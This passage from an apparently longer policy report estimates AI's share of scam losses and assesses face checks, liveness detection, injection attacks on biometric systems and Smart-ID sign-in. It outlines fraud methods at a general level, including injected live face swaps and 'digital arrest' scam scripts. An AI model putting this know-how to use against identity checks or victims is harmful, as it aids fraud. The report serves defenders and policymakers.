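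Even so, no insider described a gang that had automated the weeks of trust-building, let alone a whole scam. They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of staff made first contact and built trust before senior staff took over to extract the money. AI prices have fallen since these interviews, so trafficked labour may no longer be cheaper.

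### Experiments with cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American English speakers. In one experiment, 304 listeners, who did not know that some of the voices were synthetic, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" 100% of the time when both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, and 83% of the time when one clip was a clone. When the clips were of two different people with similar voices, listeners answered "same" 11% of the time.

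In a second experiment, 300 other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-made. They recognised 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and mistook about a third of the real voices for AI. If one call in 1,000 used a clone, a person with these error rates would suspect about 325 genuine callers in every 1,000 calls and miss the clone about 40% of the time. Advice to listen for a fake voice is therefore of little use.

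The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did somewhat better with longer ones. Someone on a live call can also ask a question that only the real person could answer. But the clones date from 2024, and newer ones are probably harder to detect.

A clone is also useful mainly when the victim knows the voice it imitates. It can help a criminal who poses as a grandchild or a company's chief executive, but adds little for one who poses as a police officer the victim has never met, because any confident voice will do. The FBI's figures are consistent with this, since "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million of the losses with the AI label.

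### Experiments with AI conversations

AI can also conduct the conversation. Figueiredo and colleagues built an automated telephone agent that got sensitive information from participants at substantial rates in controlled tests, according to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026). According to the same review, such work has measured the attack's success rate and cost, but not whether people find the voices authentic.

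Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building stage of romance-baiting. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted two partners who were both presented as human, though one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers complied with the AI's request and four with the human's. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

The sample is very small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than practised scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps (a puzzle game and a productivity tool), and people may have preferred one of them.

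*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the four studies, participants rated a political position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations with AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than conversations with elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. In the fourth study, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

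Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the source of AI's advantage. AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over debaters they had coached fell from 4.1 points to zero. A voice agent would probably lose this advantage on the telephone, because a caller can only speak as fast as the victim can listen. This is an inference, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech or repeat the donation study at human speed.

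They also found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and that participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A fraudster therefore loses little persuasive power by inventing facts.

### Why laboratory results do not give a loss figure

All these participants had agreed to take part, and most were paid. They risked at most £1, and nobody threatened them with arrest or told them to hide the conversation from their family. The experiments also left out things that can interrupt a real scam, such as a bank's warning or a relative walking into the room.

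A gang may need only one person in several thousand to pay, and an average effect on ordinary volunteers is a poor guide to how that person will respond. An experiment also measures the effect of a single conversation, whereas losses depend just as much on how many conversations criminals start and how many people answer, and neither number is public.

AI's advantage depends on the human it is compared with. If experienced criminals persuade better than students do, replacing them with AI brings a smaller gain. But even a mediocre system raises losses if it replaces nobody and adds conversations that a gang had no staff to hold.

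### Estonia's lost language barrier

Estonia looks like a natural experiment on how a language barrier affects fraud. RIA describes 2025 as the year that barrier collapsed. Estonians could once recognise many scams by bad grammar or a Russian-speaking caller, but criminals now use fluent Estonian, and losses tripled that year. RIA does not say whether the fluent callers were people or machines.

The AI explanation is that language models now write good Estonian and speech synthesis can read it aloud, so a foreign gang no longer needs anyone who knows the language. The rival explanation is that gangs recruited native speakers. Each may be true for different kinds of fraud. Translation software is enough for a phishing email or a fake investment site, but a telephone call needs either a person who speaks Estonian or a system that can listen and reply in it.

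Some indirect evidence suggests that the callers are human rather than synthetic voices. *Scammers impersonate judges in India scheme*, in Canadian Lawyer, cites a Wall Street Journal finding that "digital arrest", India's fake-police scam, had not spread widely in the West because scammers lacked people with convincing American or other Western accents. Synthetic speech is better developed in English than in Estonian, so if gangs could easily have bought a convincing accent, one would expect to see it in English first.

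Latvia also has a small language, but its losses rose by only about half in 2025. A general improvement in AI should have affected both countries, so the difference suggests a local cause, such as a gang that had found Estonian staff. However, Latvians had lost more per person than Estonians in 2024, so their language may have stopped protecting them earlier, which weakens this evidence.

A third explanation is the sale of phone numbers to fraudsters, which involves neither AI nor recruitment. In October 2025 police from several countries acted against a network that sold numbers registered in different countries, and Latvian police seized 40,000 active SIM cards. According to RIA, at least 3,200 people in Estonia, Latvia and Austria lost more than €5 million to fraud that used the network. Cheap numbers like these would help any caller, whether a person or an AI voice.

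Police and telephone companies could test the explanations with evidence of four kinds:

- Recordings. One voice on two calls at the same moment cannot be a single human caller.
- Arrests. Wage records, recruitment advertisements and Estonian-speaking suspects would point to human callers.
- Timing. Calls by people follow shifts and drop sharply after a raid. Automated calls can continue from another location.
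- Other countries. A rise in Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Finnish within a few months would suggest a new technology, and a rise in one language at a time would suggest recruitment.

Without such evidence, the Estonian figures set only an upper limit. If AI alone had removed the language barrier and that alone had tripled losses, two-thirds of the 2025 total would be due to AI. If the fraudsters had instead recruited callers who spoke the language, AI's share would be limited mostly to written messages and advertisements.

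One Estonian case certainly involved a deepfake. A video that circulated in 2025 showed President Alar Karis apparently urging people to put money into a state investment platform that guaranteed €870 a week. RIA does not link any particular loss to the video. Estonians lost nearly €6 million to investment scams that year, so even if the video had caused all of those losses, it would explain only about a fifth of the national total. The deepfake served as a more convincing advertisement. In the cases that RIA describes, an advertisement or a first message attracted the victim, and a supposed adviser then guided the payments for weeks or months.

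### The "digital arrest" script

Police and court accounts of digital arrest in India show a script that people can perform from start to finish without AI. People still often mention digital arrest and deepfakes together, and Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court calls for separate offence on digital arrests* reports that the government is preparing a law to address both.

The fraud begins with an alarming call. In a case before the Delhi High Court (2026), a woman received a WhatsApp call in March 2025 from a man who said he was a surveillance officer and that a court had ordered him to watch her bank accounts. Other callers use the national identity system as a pretext. Fraudsters accused the industrialist S.P. Oswal of misusing his Aadhaar to send a parcel of fake passports and debit cards to Malaysia, according to Bar and Bench's *Fraudsters pose as CJI in fake virtual courtroom*.

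Next the caller brings in a higher authority. In the Delhi case, the man added others to the call, one of them supposedly from the Central Bureau of Investigation, India's federal police. They told the woman she was under "digital arrest" over a money-laundering case, though Indian police have no power to make such an arrest.

The Supreme Court of India (2025) took up the complaint of elderly victims from Ambala. Fraudsters had shown them forged Supreme Court orders over WhatsApp and on video calls, and threatened them with arrest and seizure of their property. The victims transferred 10.55 million rupees under these threats.

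The callers then isolate the victim from anybody who could give advice. They kept Oswal under watch for two days by ordering him to leave Skype open on his phone around the clock. Automation could save a gang labour at this stage, since somebody has to keep up the pressure for hours.

Some gangs stage a court hearing before they demand payment. Oswal's callers told him to move his money to a "secret supervision account", and he sent 70 million rupees. Telangana Today reports the same phrase in a 2025 case in Goa, where a woman lost 26 million rupees. The shared wording suggests that gangs copy or sell scripts, which would make the fraud easy to repeat even without a language model.

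Oswal escaped when he confided in a senior colleague, who noticed inconsistencies in the story. He sent an unusually large sum. Indians filed about 298,000 complaints of digital arrest between 2022 and May 2026, with losses of 40.6 billion rupees, according to Outlook Money's *Supreme Court flags need for standalone digital arrest offence*. That is an average of about 136,000 rupees per complaint, roughly one five-hundredth of what Oswal sent.

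### Whether the fake judge was a deepfake

Oswal's hearing in August 2024 is the case most often used to link the script to AI. A supposed Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud presided via Skype. Al Jazeera's *What are digital arrests, the newest deepfake tool used by cybercriminals?* (2024) describes a "digital impersonation" of the judge.

Oswal's account does not support the headline. He told the Indian Express, as quoted by Bar and Bench, that he could not see the judge's face but heard him talk and bang a hammer on the table. The impersonator therefore did not need a deepfake of the judge's face. Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, wrote only that someone had impersonated Chandrachud. Police arrested two people and were looking for seven more, and the Bar and Bench report on the arrests does not mention synthetic media. The impersonator may have used a voice clone, but no police or court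 statement in these reports supports that.

A later case is also consistent with a human actor. Bar and Bench's *Mumbai woman loses ₹3.71 crore in ‘Judge Chandrachud’ digital arrest scam* reports that the 68-year-old victim alleges a man calling himself Judge "Chandrachud" presided over her fake hearing. Canadian Lawyer reports that investigators have also found physical sets in Cambodian scam centres that imitate American, Canadian, British and Australian police premises. Gangs would have less reason to build these sets if they could generate convincing police stations for video calls.

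Criminals sometimes use deepfakes of officials on live calls. ASEAN TechSec's *Singapore Police detail deepfake Zoom scam impersonating senior government officials* covers a police warning about one such scheme. Indian investigators should therefore record whether a case involved synthetic media separately from whether it was a digital arrest. Recording both under a single offence would leave the number of deepfakes as uncertain as it is now.

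Recent trends are also evidence against AI being the main driver of the fraud. India's Supreme Court has noted a decline in reported digital-arrest complaints, according to SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call “Kill Switch”*. Singapore's scam losses also fell in the first half of 2026, while AI systems improved quickly. The Singapore Police Force credits enforcement and new duties on Apple, Google and Meta for the fall, so AI may still have increased losses while other measures reduced them by more.

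### Counts from companies that sell detection

Companies that sell identity checks often publish counts of deepfake attempts, usually with steep growth rates. These counts don't measure losses, because a blocked attempt causes none. One criminal who tries 50 times may also be counted 50 times. The count grows when the company signs more customers or installs a better detector, even if criminals behave the same way.

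Growth rates are especially misleading when the starting number is small. A rise from 2 attempts to 62 is an increase of 3,000%. False alarms can also outnumber real cases when deepfakes are rare. If a company ran 10 million checks a year and its detector wrongly flagged one genuine customer in 1,000, it would report about 10,000 deepfakes even if there were none.

The largest problem is that most of the money never passes through these checks. In Singapore, victims make the transfer themselves in four-fifths of reported scams, and no company compares a face when they pay through their own banking app. Faked faces matter more when criminals open accounts or reset credentials. A company's figures would help there only if it published the number of checks, the share of flagged cases that a person confirmed, the number of fakes that got through, and the money lost afterwards.

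### A range for AI's contribution

A useful estimate has to separate the use of AI from its effect. A gang that polishes its messages with a language model might have taken the same money without one. Let *u* be the share of losses in which criminals used AI on the victim, and let *r* be the ratio between what they took in those cases and what they would have taken without AI. The share of losses due to AI is then

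*u* × (*r* − 1) / *r*

If AI doubles a gang's takings, *r* is 2, and half of the money the gang takes using AI is due to AI. The estimates below use the formula separately for live calls and for the text conversations of investment and romance scams, because the evidence for the two is so different.

| Case | Live calls | Text-based scams |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 7% |
| Middle | 10% (*u* = 0.5, *r* = 1.25) | 25% (*u* = 0.75, *r* = 1.5) |
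| High | 33% (*u* = 1, *r* = 1.5) | 60% (*u* = 1, *r* = 2.5) |

The low case does not use the formula. It uses the FBI's labelled shares for government impersonation and investment scams, which assumes that AI caused every labelled loss and no others. In the middle case for text, *u* comes from the compounds, where at least three-quarters of the recent insiders described AI language tools as routine. The high case for text takes *r* from the 46% and 18% compliance rates in the seven-day experiment. The other values are judgements. Those for live calls are lower because AI was no longer more persuasive than people when limited to human speed, and because a caller posing as a stranger does not need to clone a voice.

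AI accounts for an estimated 2 to 6% of 2025 losses in the low case, 13 to 21% in the middle case and 38 to 54% in the high case, with Estonia lowest and India highest each time. These estimates apply the text column to investment scams' share of losses (20% in Estonia, 37% in Singapore, 76% in India) and the live-call column to everything else. The method is crude, since some of those other losses come from fake shops and invoices rather than live calls. Estonia also needs a higher ceiling of about two-thirds, because synthetic speech may have allowed foreign gangs to run scams in Estonian. On the middle assumptions, about four-fifths or more of the money would still have been stolen in 2025 if no gang had had access to AI.

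## Testing face checks against deepfakes

A scam call needs the victim's cooperation, but a criminal who can pass a face check as somebody else needs only an image of that person and, in most systems, an identity number. In India, passing the check would remove one of the main obstacles to setting a new UPI PIN. In Singapore, a similar check protects the digital token customers use to approve bank transactions. Outsiders can judge these checks from laboratory tests, certificates and criminal cases, but each covers only part of the problem.

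### The four steps of a remote face check

The app or web page first captures a photograph or a few seconds of video. The liveness check comes next, followed by the face match. For the match, software converts the face to a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers for the face on record to produce a similarity score. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Finally, the service accepts the person, refuses them or asks for another attempt. It may base this decision only on the results of the two checks, or also consider other signs, such as a new phone or several failed checks on the same identity that day.

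Face matching cannot stop a good deepfake, because it measures only resemblance. Awudu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which deepfake videos got past face recognition more than 80% of the time when there was no robust liveness check.

Face matching does keep out ordinary impostors. The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial products at a Maryland laboratory in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). In one test, 16 systems compared selfies from 1,632 volunteers with photographs on identity documents, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The best system wrongly matched 26 of almost eight million pairs of different people. The median system made about 11 times as many false matches when the two people were demographically similar, a more realistic test because criminals can choose victims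 who look like them. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals.

### Passive and active liveness checks

A passive liveness check analyses images of the user without asking them to do anything. It looks for signs of a fake, such as the texture of paper, the glare of a screen, or a seam where software has blended one face into another. An active check asks the user to perform an action, such as turning their head, smiling or covering one eye. If the service picks the instructions at random, a criminal cannot prepare a recording that fits them.

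Random instructions are weaker against live face swapping, in which software replaces a person's face in a video stream while they move. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software reproduces the movements of the person using it, so a check that looks only for the right movement will accept the result. Instructions are still useful because an unusual pose, or a hand in front of the face, makes the swap harder and may expose errors that a passive detector can find. Instructions and passive detection therefore work better together.

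### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, the criminal holds a photograph, screen or mask in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, the criminal feeds images into the system in place of the camera's. According to Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, criminals prefer injection for deepfakes because good liveness checks now easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, whereas an injected video leaves no screen to detect and loses little or no quality. Carta edits the European specification on injection attacks and directs a laboratory that tests for them.

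Carta separates the false images from the means of getting them into the system, and each needs its own defence.

| Defence | Photograph, screen or mask | Injected video |
|---|---|---|
| Passive analysis of the image | The main defence | Finds only errors in the fake face itself |
| Random instructions | Stop photographs and recordings, but a person in a mask can follow them | Stop recordings, but a live face swap can follow them |
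| Checks on the camera, app and phone | No use, because all three are genuine | The main defence |
| A human reviewer | May notice a mask or a strange background | Weak if the fake is good |

Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider injection attacks far more scalable than masks, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, because a mask has to be made for each victim and worn by somebody, while an injection attack that works once can be repeated with other faces.

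Researchers are looking for further signs of injection. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) covers how to recognise software that poses as a camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) covers the phone's movement during a selfie. A hand-held phone always moves a little, and images from another source may not match that movement.

### Ten million checks a day

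A liveness check can fail by accepting an attack or by refusing a genuine person. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures the first error, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures the second. Any supplier can lower one rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other, so neither rate is very informative alone.

Suppose a service runs 10 million face checks a day, close to the 9.4 million a day that Aadhaar averaged in November 2025. If one check in 10,000 is an attack and both error rates are 1%, the service accepts 10 of the 1,000 attacks each day and refuses about 100,000 genuine people.

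About 99% of the people the face check refuses are genuine (99,990 of 100,980). A refusal is very weak evidence of fraud, so a bank that froze accounts after a single failed face check would mostly freeze those of honest customers. The ten successful attacks a day amount to about 3,650 a year.

Allowing repeated attempts helps both genuine users and attackers. If attempts were independent, only about 1,000 genuine people a day would fail twice in a row, but an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. Limiting attempts per identity and per device might therefore improve security as much as a better detector. In practice attempts are not independent, because a person with a poor camera tends to fail again, and an attacker whose method beats the detector tends to succeed again.

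### The rule of three

Suppliers often advertise that no attack succeeded in a test. This result is more reassuring the more attempts the test included. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

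Even if all 300 attacks fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, the rate that let in ten criminals a day in the example. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same 95% confidence, a laboratory would need 3,000 attempts without a success.

The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and use the kind of attack being assessed. A laboratory that tries one mask 300 times learns mainly about that mask. If it tries six masks 50 times each without success, the upper limit on each mask's success rate is 6%. Failed mask attacks don't show how often injected video would succeed.

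### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. It describes how to run the tests and report the two error rates, but it sets no pass mark and leaves laboratories some choice in the attacks they use. Two products certified under the standard may therefore have been tested against different masks. Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute, has listed "required attacks in tests" as a possible future part of the standard.

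The standard does not cover injection attacks. For years it was the benchmark for presentation attacks while injection attacks had no equivalent, according to ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, published in November 2024, was the first benchmark for injection attacks.

Carta describes a European test with two phases. The laboratory first looks for an attack that gets through, then tries to reproduce it and rates how difficult the attack was. The test has three levels (basic, substantial and high), which require different numbers of attacks and days of testing. This method suits injection attacks better than an error rate does, because an attack that can be reproduced at will has a success rate near 100%, however many other attacks failed.

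According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, certification under the European specification includes no testing of presentation attacks, so a buyer needs evidence under both standards. The specification does include tests of whether the product refuses genuine users.

An international standard on injection attacks, ISO/IEC 25456, is in development. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a first working draft in April 2025, and ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists the project as still at the working-draft stage. Its scope excludes presentation attacks too, as well as injected images that a system rejects only for poor quality and the evaluation of cryptographic parts such as secure elements, the protected chips that hold a phone's keys. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that publication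 is planned for 2027 and that the testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests up to the European specification's third level in June 2026.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, already requires injection testing, with documented evidence, in its standard for identity proofing. The standard covers the services behind electronic signatures, so it matters for Estonians who set up Smart-ID remotely. It does not bind India, Brazil or Singapore, but their governments could require the same tests in contracts.

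Even a full set of certificates covers only one version of a product on the day of the test. The supplier may have updated the software since then, and criminals will have updated their tools. A certificate for the liveness check also does not cover what the service does when a genuine person fails, such as sending a one-time code, so a criminal can fail on purpose to reach that weaker route. Buyers should therefore ask for the number of attempts per attack type, the test date, the software version, the phones used and the refusal rate by age group, and should repeat the test on their own installation.

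### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

The liveness part of RIVR is the best public evidence on commercial products under presentation attack. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems met the limit on accepted attacks, and only two others came close. Three of the six active systems met that limit, but only two of the six met the limit on refusing genuine people.

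Some systems did well, so unusually hard conditions cannot explain these results. The best passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks, refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, and took 2.3 seconds. One active system accepted no attacks but refused about 6% of genuine users. A buyer who picks a certified-looking product without seeing its test results could get any of these levels of performance.

Results varied as widely in an earlier round of the department's tests. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while the median error rate on photographs and screens was 2% and the highest was 88%.

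Detectors do much worse on deepfakes that were not in their training data. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) used up-to-date generators to make more than 500,000 deepfake images and tested modern detectors on them. They scored each detector by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image. Guessing scores 50%. Fewer than half the detectors scored above 60%, and the worst scored 50%. The compression that phones and networks routinely apply to images lowered scores significantly.

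Unlike those detectors, a face check analyses video rather than single images, can give instructions, and can inspect the device. Firc and colleagues tested whether instructions help. Six volunteers held 108 live sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36, and in the other 72 they used a live face swap to imitate one of 24 other people, with the fake video injected into the system. The detector had not been trained on either of the two face-swap programs.

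The detector's AUC was 87.8% while the volunteers held still and averaged 98.8% across the requested gestures. Head turns and combined actions seemed to help most, though the differences between gestures were mostly too small to be certain. Smiles and other expressions brought no clear gain. Covering part of the face made detection worse against one of the programs, which Firc and colleagues had run with a setting that preserves objects in front of the face. A challenge that worked against older fakes can therefore stop working once the software adapts.

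Attacks also took longer to satisfy the check, with medians of 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two programs, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Response time alone had an AUC of 73%. Much of the delay may come from the processing rather than the person, so faster hardware could reduce it.

The complete system, including its pass-or-fail rules, accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true acceptance rate for attacks could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 10%, and the true refusal rate for genuine sessions from 3% to 26%. The uncertainty is larger still because the sessions came from only six people. Firc and colleagues also dropped sessions that ran out of time. A real service would refuse those, so it would probably turn away more genuine users and more attackers than these percentages suggest.

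Applying the measured rates to the illustrative service gives an idea of what they would mean in a country of India's size.

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine people refused | Successful attacks a day | Genuine refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1% | 1% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Best passive system in RIVR | 1.7% | under 0.5% | 17 | under 50,000 |
| Active system that met all RIVR thresholds | 3.3% | 4.8% | 33 | 480,000 |
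| Active system with no successful attacks in RIVR | 0% | about 6% | none seen | about 600,000 |
| Firc and colleagues' system | 2.8% | 11.1% | 28 | 1.1 million |

The last row should not be ranked against the others because RIVR used presentation attacks, while Firc and colleagues used injected face swaps, which are harder to detect in the image alone. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department is extending RIVR to deepfakes and AI-made identity documents, which will soon allow a fairer comparison.

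### Brazil's faked faces

Criminals have already beaten a government face check on a large scale. On 13 May 2025 Brazil's Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group that had been entering other people's gov.br accounts by imitating their faces. Brownpipe's *Operação policial mira grupo que burlava biometria facial no Gov.br* reports five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. The group got into about 3,000 accounts, according to *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025), a legal opinion column in the newspaper Correio Braziliense. At ten successful attacks a day, the illustrative service would lose 3,000 accounts in about ten months.

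Souza Júnior lists deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks among the methods. A mask is a presentation attack, and a better passive check might catch it. A deepfake could have been either a presentation attack or an injection attack. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2025) reports that artificial blinking, smiling and head turns got past the liveness check. If so, asking for movement was not enough. The share of each method is more useful than the total for learning from the case.

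The same newspaper reports that the criminals used false faces on gov.br to collect money due to the account holders and to take out payroll-deducted loans in the victims' names through Meu INSS, the social security app.

Banks have had the same problem. In October 2024, in an operation called "DeGenerative AI", the Civil Police of Brazil's Federal District broke up a gang that specialised in getting into other people's bank accounts, and attributed some 550 attempts to it. The number of attempts does not measure how good the banks' checks were. If the checks accepted 1% of attacks, 550 attempts would have given the gang access to five or six accounts, and if they accepted half, 275.

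According to the OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026), a third group used AI-made faces to pass telecoms companies' checks, take over victims' phone lines and reach their financial accounts, until Brazilian police broke it up in April 2026. The OECD's monitor uses AI to write these summaries from news reports, so the details deserve some caution. The method is plausible, though, because many banks still treat control of a phone number as proof of identity.

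The public learned of all three groups through police operations. An operator can count the attacks it blocks, but a successful impersonation looks like an ordinary sign-in and does not appear in its statistics until a victim complains or the police find evidence. To estimate how many attacks succeed, the operator has to attack its own service, using testers who impersonate consenting volunteers.

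### India's warning

In June 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the Home Ministry, warned financial institutions that criminals could use deepfakes to get around face authentication, liveness checks, account recovery and Video-KYC, according to Outlook Money's *Centre warns of AI-driven identity fraud risks in financial sector*. In Video-KYC, a bank employee verifies a new customer over a video call. The OECD monitor's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Facial Authentication and Commit Financial Fraud* rightly classes the advisory as a hazard rather than an incident, because it warns of a credible threat and does not report realised harm. The government published no count of cases with the warning, which is not evidence of how often Aadhaar's face check has failed. Police in Ahmedabad have, however, investigated a case that depended on a changed phone number.

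*AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, criminals collect facial data through deceptive video calls. "Digital arrest" scams would supply plenty of it, since the callers keep their victims on camera for hours. Even a victim who refuses to pay the fake police officer may have given away enough footage for a face swap.

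The advice for individuals is to lock their biometrics, which stops anyone from using them for Aadhaar authentication until the holder unlocks them. The lock protects only checks that go through Aadhaar, and it helps only people who know about it and can manage the app. CyberPeace's *Your Face Is No Longer Your Password* reports that the centre considers first-generation liveness checks insufficient and wants banks to combine deepfake detection with signals from the device, the network and the customer's behaviour. The laboratory results support this, because image analysis performs worst against injected video.

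### Copied fingerprints in Aadhaar payments

India had an earlier failure with fingerprint checks. The Aadhaar-enabled Payment System lets people withdraw cash from a local agent with their Aadhaar number, the name of their bank and a fingerprint. They don't need a card, phone or PIN, which is convenient in villages without a bank branch. Criminals copied fingerprints, in some cases from property documents that state governments had published online, and used them to empty accounts.

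Using a copied fingerprint is a presentation attack. In February 2023 UIDAI responded with a liveness check, software that compares the ridge pattern with the full image of the finger to judge whether the print is live. State governments also began to hide the prints on published deeds. Victims could not change their fingerprints, so the stolen copies remain useful wherever a sensor lacks a good check.

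This fraud needed no AI. It also shows why agents need supervision, because the withdrawals took place at an agent's counter. An agent who doesn't look at the customer's finger, or who is part of the fraud, adds no protection.

### Who is wrongly refused

Most of the people a face check harms are genuine users. An average refusal rate doesn't show how unevenly that harm is spread. If a service refuses 1% of its users overall but 5% of a group that makes up a tenth of them, that group accounts for half of all refusals, and the refusal rate for everyone else is under 0.6%.

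Error rates probably differ by age. Paravision, which sells passive liveness checks, reports that earlier Department of Homeland Security tests found higher error rates for older users on active systems. Paravision has a commercial reason to stress this finding, but it is plausible. Older people may find it harder to follow instructions within a time limit, and their recorded photograph may be decades old. Some people with disabilities may be unable to turn their head or cover one eye, and people who can't see the screen may not be able to follow on-screen instructions.

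In the same round of tests, Biometric Update reports, error rates also varied significantly by smartphone model, both for genuine users and for attacks. People with cheap phones are therefore likely to be refused more, and they are often the people who depend most on benefit payments.

Small studies cannot settle these questions. Firc and colleagues tested volunteers aged 24 to 51 from one broad ethnic group, so their 11.1% refusal rate may be too high or too low for India or Brazil. A national operator has far better data and could publish refusals by age, region and phone model, along with the number of people who never get through. That number matters because someone who never passes may lose a pension, whereas a second attempt takes only a few seconds. Publishing these figures becomes more urgent as banks start to require face checks for large transfers too.

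### Chips, device checks and visits in person

A service can make face checks safer by relying on them less, for example by also reading the chip in a passport or identity card. The issuing state signs the data on the chip, so a phone can verify that nobody has altered the photograph. A picture of the document doesn't provide that assurance. None of the seven products in RIVR that validate photographed documents was robust, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

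In remote account opening, a criminal who supplies both the document and the face can make them match. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes criminals who prepare a false document and then generate a face to match it. Taking the photograph from a signed chip or a government record removes this weakness, because the criminal must then imitate one real person. With a chip, the criminal must also have that person's document, and a thief who has it must still pass the face check.

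Estonia can rely on chips because nearly everybody has one, but India cannot because Aadhaar letters and cards contain no chip, and many people have phones that could not read one. Like a chip, India's central record stops a criminal from supplying the reference photograph, but it does not require any object that the real person holds.

Device attestation addresses injection more directly. The phone's protected hardware sends the service a signed statement that the phone is genuine and the app unaltered. This works only in an app on a reasonably recent phone, so attackers can inject images more easily if the service also accepts face checks through a web browser. Attestation also doesn't prove that the images came from the camera. A signature from the camera itself would, but experts at the European Association for Biometrics think it is unlikely to become mandatory soon because many consumer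 cameras lack that protection. A strict rule would also shut out people with old phones, and the liveness check already refuses many of them more often.

An in-person visit prevents injection, provided that the official uses the office's own camera and looks at the visitor. Visits cannot replace 10 million remote checks a day, but they can serve as a fallback. In the illustration, about 1,000 people a day fail twice, and a large country could easily see them all at its offices. If everyone who failed once had to go, the offices would have to handle 100,000 visitors a day, and a villager might lose a day's wages to correct a false rejection.

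In-person visits also make sense for rare, high-risk steps, such as recovering an account after the holder has lost both phone and card. Their weak point is the staff, since a corrupt official can approve an impostor as easily as a corrupt agent can accept a copied fingerprint. The office should therefore record who approved each case and have a second person review a sample.

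## Protecting sign-in, approvals and changes of phone or device

A criminal who cannot imitate a victim's face may still persuade the victim to complete a sign-in or a payment. In the Estonian cases below, callers either talked victims into entering their PINs or set up a new credential of their own, so they did not have to break the strong cryptography that Estonia's credentials rely on.

### What a valid signature proves

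When a customer signs in to a bank with Smart-ID, the bank sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once. The customer enters PIN1, and the phone and SK ID Solutions' servers jointly sign the challenge. The bank checks the signature against the customer's public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the phone and the PIN, and a copied signature won't work for a later sign-in because the bank will send a different challenge.

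A valid signature lets the bank conclude that the person with the phone and the PIN approved the request, but not that the same person made it. A sign-in often involves two devices, one with the bank's page open in a browser and a phone showing the request. In the older Smart-ID procedure, whoever is at the browser types the customer's personal code, and a request appears on the customer's phone. The personal code is not secret, so a criminal can start a sign-in from anywhere. If the customer then enters PIN1, the criminal gains access to the account through their own browser, even though every cryptographic step has worked correctly.

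Smart-ID and Mobile-ID show a four-digit control code on both the customer's phone and the screen where the request started, so that customers can check that a request is theirs. This helps someone who receives an unexpected request. It gives little protection during a scam call, because the criminal can read out the code shown in their own browser, which makes the call sound more official.

### The courier, the bank and the police

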